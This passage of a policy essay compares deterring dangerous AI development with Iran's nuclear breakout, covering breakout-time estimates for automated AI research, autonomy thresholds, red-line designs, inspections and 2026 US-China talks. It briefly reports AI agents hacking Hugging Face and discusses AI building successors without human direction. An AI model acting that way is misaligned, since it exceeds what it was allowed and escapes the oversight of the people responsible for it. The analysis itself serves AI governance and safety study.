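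Progress could also become extremely fast without full autonomy. The Decoder describes three futures sketched by Anthropic: the trend stalls, AI does far more of the work while people keep control of the direction, or AI builds its own successors unaided. Anthropic sees itself on the second path, where a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. In the simple formula, a hundredfold gain per person would require 99 percent automation. A rival government might find such a gain as threatening as an intelligence recursion, even though people would still set the direction.

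### What would an AI breakout time measure?

AI breakout time could be defined as the time between a decision to remove human direction from research and the point where the resulting AI gives its owner a decisive advantage. Like Iran's breakout time, it would exclude the time needed to turn that capability into military or political power.

| Input for uranium | Counterpart in AI research | Who knows it |
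|---|---|---|
| Stock of enriched uranium | Ability of the best models, including unreleased ones | The company, and any evaluator it admits |
| Number and type of centrifuges | Chips available for research | The company; outsiders can make rough estimates |
| Separative work per centrifuge | Pace of research without human direction | Nobody yet |
| Separative work needed for the next step | Whether each advance makes the next easier or harder | Nobody |
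| 25 kg of uranium at 90 percent | The capability that would be decisive | Nobody, because there is no agreed definition |

The fourth row makes the calculation especially unreliable. A centrifuge's output is roughly constant, but the pace of research may not be.

Suppose a decisive capability is four years away at the old pace, and research is now going twice as fast. If that pace holds, the breakout time is 24 months. If the pace doubles after each year's worth of progress, the four years' worth takes 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, or about 11 months in all. If discoveries get harder and each year's worth takes 50% longer than the one before, the total is 6, 9, 13.5 and 20.25 months, or about 49 months, slightly longer than at the old pace. All three cases start from the same models, chips and speed, so inspectors could not tell them apart on the first day, even with a perfect inspection.

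The starting point is also uncertain. Anthropic told METR about three unreleased models that it had finished training between July and October. Anyone judging by its public releases would have underestimated its position, much as an analyst who didn't know about a secret stock of uranium would overestimate Iran's breakout time. The company also disclosed that 6 percent of its research computing power went to safety work in one week of July, but it called off METR's planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. Outside access may improve. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to let several outside organisations place evaluators inside it, with access comparable to its employees'.

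### Thresholds that already exist

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* sets out two thresholds for automated research, which emerged from a workshop of 20 experts. At Threshold One, AI agents automate most of a company's internal research and engineering. A company reaches it when doing without AI agents in its software research would hurt productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers.

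No company will run that experiment, but a company can estimate the result. If halving the staff would halve output, the company crosses the threshold when AI more than doubles its output. If halving the staff would reduce output by only 29 percent, because each additional researcher contributes less than the last, a speed-up of 1.4 times is enough. The AI Futures Project's estimate for Anthropic is 1.7 times, between these two figures. This estimate is only a rough guide because it measures progress in the models rather than the productivity of software research, but Anthropic may already be close to Threshold One or past it.

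Threshold Two is closer to a breakout time. A company crosses it when its AI agents could quickly, for example within a year, reach capabilities catastrophic enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents must be able to do this with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training, and with help from no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills. According to the paper, this may never happen.

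The paper proposes no metric for Threshold Two and describes both thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". It suggests warning signs for Threshold One, including how much code agents write and how helpful employees find the agents. In 2026, Anthropic's figures for code and self-reported productivity far exceeded the measured pace of progress, which suggests that these two signs are poor guides on their own.

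Some writers avoid the question of autonomy by measuring the speed-up directly. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* proposes terms such as "3x AI" for a system that triples the speed of research labour. It has a separate category for AI that beats top human experts at virtually every mental task, works at least twice as fast and costs no more than five times as much. This category gives the scale something like an end point. A company using the scale would still have to estimate how fast it would have worked without AI.

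AI companies have their own thresholds. In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the evidence in that section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the sample size and question framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. The review applied only to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models.

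By November that possibility had become the main issue. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the company seemed to have crossed it, based on her reading of the policy and her colleagues' report. McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy. Anthropic's automation index showed no part of the research as fully automated. Anthropic had therefore arguably crossed a red line based on pace, but would not have crossed one set at full autonomy. Netanyahu's red line on Iran was ambiguous in the same way in 2013.

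OpenAI tightened its safeguards as its models advanced. After its agents hacked the AI model host Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and raised its standards for monitoring, alignment and security. It has said that it will slow or stop if it finds that continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk, but its September account of its progress towards an automated researcher doesn't specify a degree of automation at which that would happen.

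## What can AI deterrence borrow from the nuclear record?

AI companies have not settled on their own limits, and a government that wants to deter a rival would have to set limits for companies it cannot inspect. Critics of MAIM, the proposal that states threaten to disable one another's destabilising AI projects, doubt that any usable limit exists. Its defenders reply that deterrence has never needed perfect red lines. Iran's history partly supports both sides, and it is more useful for designing limits and inspections than for judging threats of force.

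### The critics and the replies

MIRI thinks a red line at fully automated AI research would come too late. Once a state has deployed AI systems that can do all the research, a rival would have to notice and respond almost at once. An earlier line, drawn at the abilities that make such research possible, would have to cover a broad range of normal development, because those abilities improve along with ordinary ones such as programming. Developers also cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and they can improve a model considerably after training it. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance.

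Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation without people is specific enough to justify a response. They write that most projections put superintelligence months to years after the start of such a recursion, which would leave time to act. If the interval proved shorter, inspections could support earlier red lines with wider safety margins. Nobody has observed such a recursion, so the case for drawing the line as late as its start depends on a forecast.

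Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. They think AI lacks four of them: an unmistakable act to respond to, early warning, certainty about who attacked, and a shared understanding of the standoff. They are unsure whether AI has the other three: means of retaliation that would survive an attack, retaliation that would succeed, and technology that would stay under its owner's control.

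Hendrycks and Khoja call this the wrong test because MAIM relies on preemption, not retaliation. Sabotage sets a project back whether or not its owner knows who did it. That answers the points about attribution and retaliation, but relying on preemption makes the missing red line and the poor visibility more serious, because a state that preempts has to act on an estimate instead of responding to an attack that has already happened.

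The danger of acting on bad estimates is central to a critique by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates their argument that intelligence on a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attack. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Each would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia", and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

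Hendrycks and Khoja agree that misjudgement could start a conflict, but they attribute the danger to the race for superintelligence itself. They argue that rivals would be tempted to attack with or without a doctrine, and that MAIM would add talks, inspections and an agreed ladder of responses. This is a reasonable defence of those additions but a weaker one of the threat of sabotage, since governments could hold talks and agree on inspections without making that threat.

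The RAND critics also doubt that a threat to destroy a project would stop a state from pursuing it, because the state would be about as badly off giving the project up as having it destroyed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats could still steer a determined state towards safer methods if its rivals reserved their harshest responses for the riskiest ones. That aim is more modest than preventing superintelligence, and probably more achievable.

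### Can a vague line deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need precise lines announced in advance. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that line is. Delaney gives a similar example in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country would shoot.

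The American warning can also count against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar warning in the 2018 review of US nuclear policy as a reason China might not dare attack an American AI project. If a vague threat deters attacks on the American power grid, it may also deter attacks on American data centres.

Iran's experience suggests another limit to these examples. A government can respect a vague line against attacking power grids by not attacking any power grid. Iran, however, was already enriching uranium and had to guess how much would be too much. It had not recently passed a new enrichment limit when Israel attacked in June 2025. AI companies are closer to Iran's position because they are already automating research. Vague warnings may still have had some effect on Iran, since they came before it diluted a small amount of its enriched uranium in early 2024.

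Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a red line can be too vague, and they reject "artificial general intelligence" as a trigger. They expect continuing talks to clarify how each side would respond to particular developments. Talks with Iran provided this kind of clarity in 2013 and 2015 by setting numerical limits, which Iran observed for years. But Iran also got sanctions relief, and the talks that began in 2021 failed while its programme grew, which suggests that talks can clarify a line without giving the other side enough reason to respect it.

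If talks fail, Hendrycks and Khoja, like Delaney, expect early, limited escalation to show that a state has crossed a line. Iran's record offers little encouragement. The country began enriching uranium to 60 percent just after the 2021 explosion at Natanz, and its stock of that uranium kept growing after Israel's strikes in 2024. An attack can demonstrate resolve without making clear what the other side should stop doing, or what it would gain by stopping.

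Delaney roughly estimates the odds that deterrence would work if the United States led in AI and China tried to stop it. He gives about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power to an American superintelligence. If China expected this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would act to delay the project by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is about 25 percent. These numbers are one analyst's guesses, but they show how a plan that depends on three fairly likely steps can still be unlikely to work.

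### Five ways to draw a line

The simplest design is a single line at full automation, with a severe response to anyone who crosses it. The nuclear equivalent is a ban on assembling a bomb. A company would cross the line if its agents chose the research questions, ran the experiments and trained the next model without anyone approving any step. It could avoid crossing by having one manager sign off on each training run, even if she approved every one, and would still get most of the benefit of automation. The line would also leave very little time to respond. Israel would not rely on a line at bomb assembly for Iran, and a state monitoring a rival's software would have even more reason to doubt that it could detect the last step in advance.

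An earlier line would leave more time, as the 2015 agreement did by keeping Iran about a year from a bomb's worth of material. The margin it needs depends on how fast the rival is moving and how long a response takes:

margin = rate of advance × (time to detect a breach + time to respond)

If detection takes three months and sanctions or diplomacy take another six to work, a red line needs a margin of nine months' progress. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research that its Claude models led rose by about 5 percentage points a month. At that rate the margin is 45 points, so a line meant to prevent full automation could be no higher than 55 percent. If the rate doubled, the margin would be 90 points and the line would have to be at 10 percent, which Anthropic passed in May. These figures are only illustrative, because the share may not rise steadily and Anthropic rates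 its own work. An early line would probably fail because progress would use up the margin before governments agreed on a number. It would also restrict ordinary commercial work, and exceeding it by a point or two would look harmless.

Governments could instead judge several indicators together, as Levite and Dalton do with their five measures of a nuclear programme. For AI, the indicators might be the share of research tasks that AI leads, the pace of progress, the computing power under agents' control and how often people overrule them. A company could not satisfy this test by keeping one number low. But the indicators can conflict. Claude, for example, writes most of Anthropic's new code but leads only about a quarter of its research. Governments would have to decide which figure mattered most, and Lebovic's work on Iran suggests that they would do so based on their view of the rival's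 intentions. The rival therefore could not tell in advance whether it was complying.

A limit on computing power is the closest equivalent to the caps on Iran's centrifuges and uranium. Two governments might declare their large data centres and cap the number of advanced chips used for AI research. MIRI favours a limit of this kind and accepts that it would delay some of the benefits of AI.

Chips are easier to count than degrees of autonomy, but a fixed cap on computing power loosens as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given result halved every year, a company within the cap could, after three years, get results that would have taken eight times the cap at the start. Better centrifuges posed the same problem in Iran, and the 2015 agreement dealt with it by allowing Iran to produce enriched uranium only with its oldest centrifuge model. Companies could also get around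 a cap by spreading their work over many small or hidden sites, as Wildeford and Delaney warn, or by using chips in other countries, which a cap would miss if it counted only the chips a country owned. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

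The remaining design replaces one large threat with a graduated response to each step. Salami tactics work mainly because no single step seems worth a war, and smaller responses address that. Suppose each step does a government 3 units of harm and gains its rival 2. A sanction that does 1 unit of harm to the government and 4 to the rival is worth imposing if it prevents even one further step. If the rival expects the sanction, it has no reason to take the first step. For AI, a government might demand consultations when a rival's company passed an agreed level of automation, suspend chip licences if the company refused inspectors, and add trade sanctions if it went further.

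The nuclear counterpart is the series of censures, resolutions and sanctions against Iran, which also shows how this design could fail. Iran kept enriching through years of sanctions, and American officials at times held back even from censure. Small penalties also lose their effect if they stay in place after the other side has stepped back. MAIM's escalation ladder is also graduated, but its lower rungs are espionage and sabotage, which are harder to lift in return for compliance than sanctions are.

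The ratings in the table are judgements of how the five designs fare against the four weaknesses that Altman and Miller identified in nuclear red lines.

| Design | Arbitrary? | Imprecise? | Incomplete? | Unverifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | Least of the five | Yes, because human approval can be a formality | Yes, it allows nearly full automation | Yes, without access to the company |
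| Earlier line with a margin | Yes | Yes, until governments agree on a measure | Partly, because companies can reclassify tasks | Mostly |
| Several indicators | Partly | Yes, because the weights are open to dispute | Least of the five | Partly |
| Computing power | Yes | No, once governments define which chips count | Yes, because better methods need fewer chips | Least of the five, at declared sites |
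| Graduated responses | Yes, but a small penalty suits a small breach | As imprecise as the measure they use | As incomplete as the measure they use | As hard to verify as the measure they use |

A cap on computing power with graduated responses is probably the most promising combination, because governments could measure what they were limiting and might actually impose the penalties. They could then use indicators of automation to decide when to revise the cap. They could also keep a line at full automation as an outer limit, but relying on that line alone would be risky.

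### Why inspection comes first

All these designs depend on one side knowing roughly what the other is doing. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a breach it could detect only through the inspections it is demanding. The state could threaten other targets, such as assets unrelated to dangerous AI, but its rival would have good reason to resist the blackmail. The state would also need to check carefully any information it obtained this way.

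Hendrycks and Khoja agree that precise restrictions require transparency and verification. They expect deterrence to give states a reason to accept both. Iran's history partly supports this view, because sanctions helped bring Iran to the negotiations that produced closer inspection. But the IAEA was already counting Iran's uranium and centrifuges before those negotiations. Diplomats could set a 300 kg limit on the uranium stockpile because inspectors knew how much Iran had and could check that the stockpile had shrunk.

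AI has no such baseline. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* assumes that the United States has been watching China's AI progress since about 2015 and that China watches American companies in turn. That kind of monitoring may reveal a new data centre, but not who is directing the research inside it. Even METR, with internal data and access to staff, could estimate Anthropic's speed-up only within a wide range, and a foreign intelligence service would usually have less information.

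Inspections can begin before governments agree on a limit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no ceiling on enrichment, but inspectors still measure the uranium that its members declare. Governments could likewise start by declaring large data centres and letting inspectors count the chips, and decide later how many to allow. Delaney explains that inspections matter even to states that want an agreement to last, because each is under pressure to break it first if neither is confident that the other is complying.

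### What an attack would hide

Military force can destroy equipment but leave the attacker less certain of what remains. In Iran, for example, inspectors lost track of the enriched uranium after the strikes.

The same could happen with AI. Suppose a government knows the location of 90 percent of a rival's research chips and destroys 80 percent of those in an attack. The rival loses 72 percent of its chips and keeps 28 percent, of which 18 points survived at known sites and 10 were at sites the attacker never knew about. If the rival then moves the surviving chips and expels any inspectors, the attacker will not know where 28 percent of the original chips are, up from 10 percent before the attack.

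Models would be harder to track than chips or Iran's uranium, because a company can keep copies of a trained model in several places. Its researchers would also remember what they had learned. Delaney thinks a state might carry on in hardened underground data centres or by spreading training across many sites, though building those defences would take time and money. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes in its essay, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both slowed down, but neither stopped. MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small.

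An attack might still be worthwhile if governments used the resulting delay to negotiate. But it would be a poor way to enforce a continuing limit, because the attacker would know less about the next breach than about the last one.

### Making it safe to hold back

A state that stopped short of automating its AI research would, like Iran, doubt that restraint would protect it from attack. It would also fear that its rival might continue and gain an overwhelming lead, so it would need assurances on both points.

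Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress, and that Washington make this official doctrine and be more open about its own position. He concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. An unconditional promise would also give up the threat on which MAIM depends. A conditional promise could keep some of the reassurance and some of the threat if each government agreed not to attack or sabotage the other's AI projects for as long as inspectors could confirm compliance with the agreed limits.

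The fear of being overtaken is harder to relieve. Delaney thinks China might limit its own development if the United States did the same, and that this would make Washington more willing to compromise. But he finds it hard to imagine a promise that would still bind the United States once superintelligence had made it dominant. He suggests the United States could require its AI models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a model without that safeguard. China would then have to verify how those models had been trained, and the United States might not want to accept such a constraint.

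Mazarr draws a more hopeful conclusion from gradual progress than other critics of MAIM. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment offers one state complete dominance. Rivals would then have less reason to attack. This fits Fearon's finding that war becomes more likely when power is about to shift in one large jump. Mazarr's argument therefore depends on progress staying gradual, and he accepts that a single profound threshold could change his conclusion.

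Mazarr's alternative relies mainly on resilience, which includes dispersing and protecting AI infrastructure and preparing society for AI-enabled attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also aims to reduce the risk of conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, without disrupting American technological progress. A state that could survive an attack would have less need to strike first. But Mazarr's measures include concealment, which would make inspection harder, and Hendrycks and Khoja would see a sign of hostile intent if a rival hardened its projects while refusing to be transparent. Iran's underground plant at Fordow similarly alarmed Israel, which feared losing the ability to destroy it. States could reduce the problem by protecting their data centres while still declaring them and admitting inspectors.

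A state that accepts limits would also want something in return. Iran kept to its limits longest when it was getting sanctions relief. For AI, the equivalent might be access to chips or a share in the benefits of advanced systems, along with an assurance that ordinary commercial work could continue. Unlike the American commitment to Iran, that assurance would have to survive a change of government.

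### What governments have agreed

No government appears to have publicly adopted a red line on automating AI research. The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks and have announced some general principles.

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials think such talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a sensible reason for Washington to take part, but it also gives Beijing a reason to disclose little.

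After President Trump and President Xi met in Washington that September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to the White House, the presidents also agreed that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*). That agreement set a red line for Iran at the weapon itself, but the presidents announced no red line for AI.

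The two presidents next met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had said that the two sides would advance the dialogue there. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the dialogue's aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and establishing the incident channel. There appears to be no public report of a separate session of the dialogue, so the summit may have served as the planned exchange.

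The most specific result was an understanding on military AI. Bessent said afterwards that both sides agreed no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement from the talks. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. They have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. Even a strict version would cover only the use of AI in war, so a company could automate all its research without breaching it.

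China's public account was more general. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The same report says China opposes the chip restrictions that Washington had tightened three days before the meeting. Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead. Neither position would do much to reassure a rival considering restraint.

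On 20 November Trump said he and Xi had agreed to establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had argued that regulation would hold back American innovation. At the Shenzhen summit that week, he had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The announcement did not specify what the guardrails would restrict, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.
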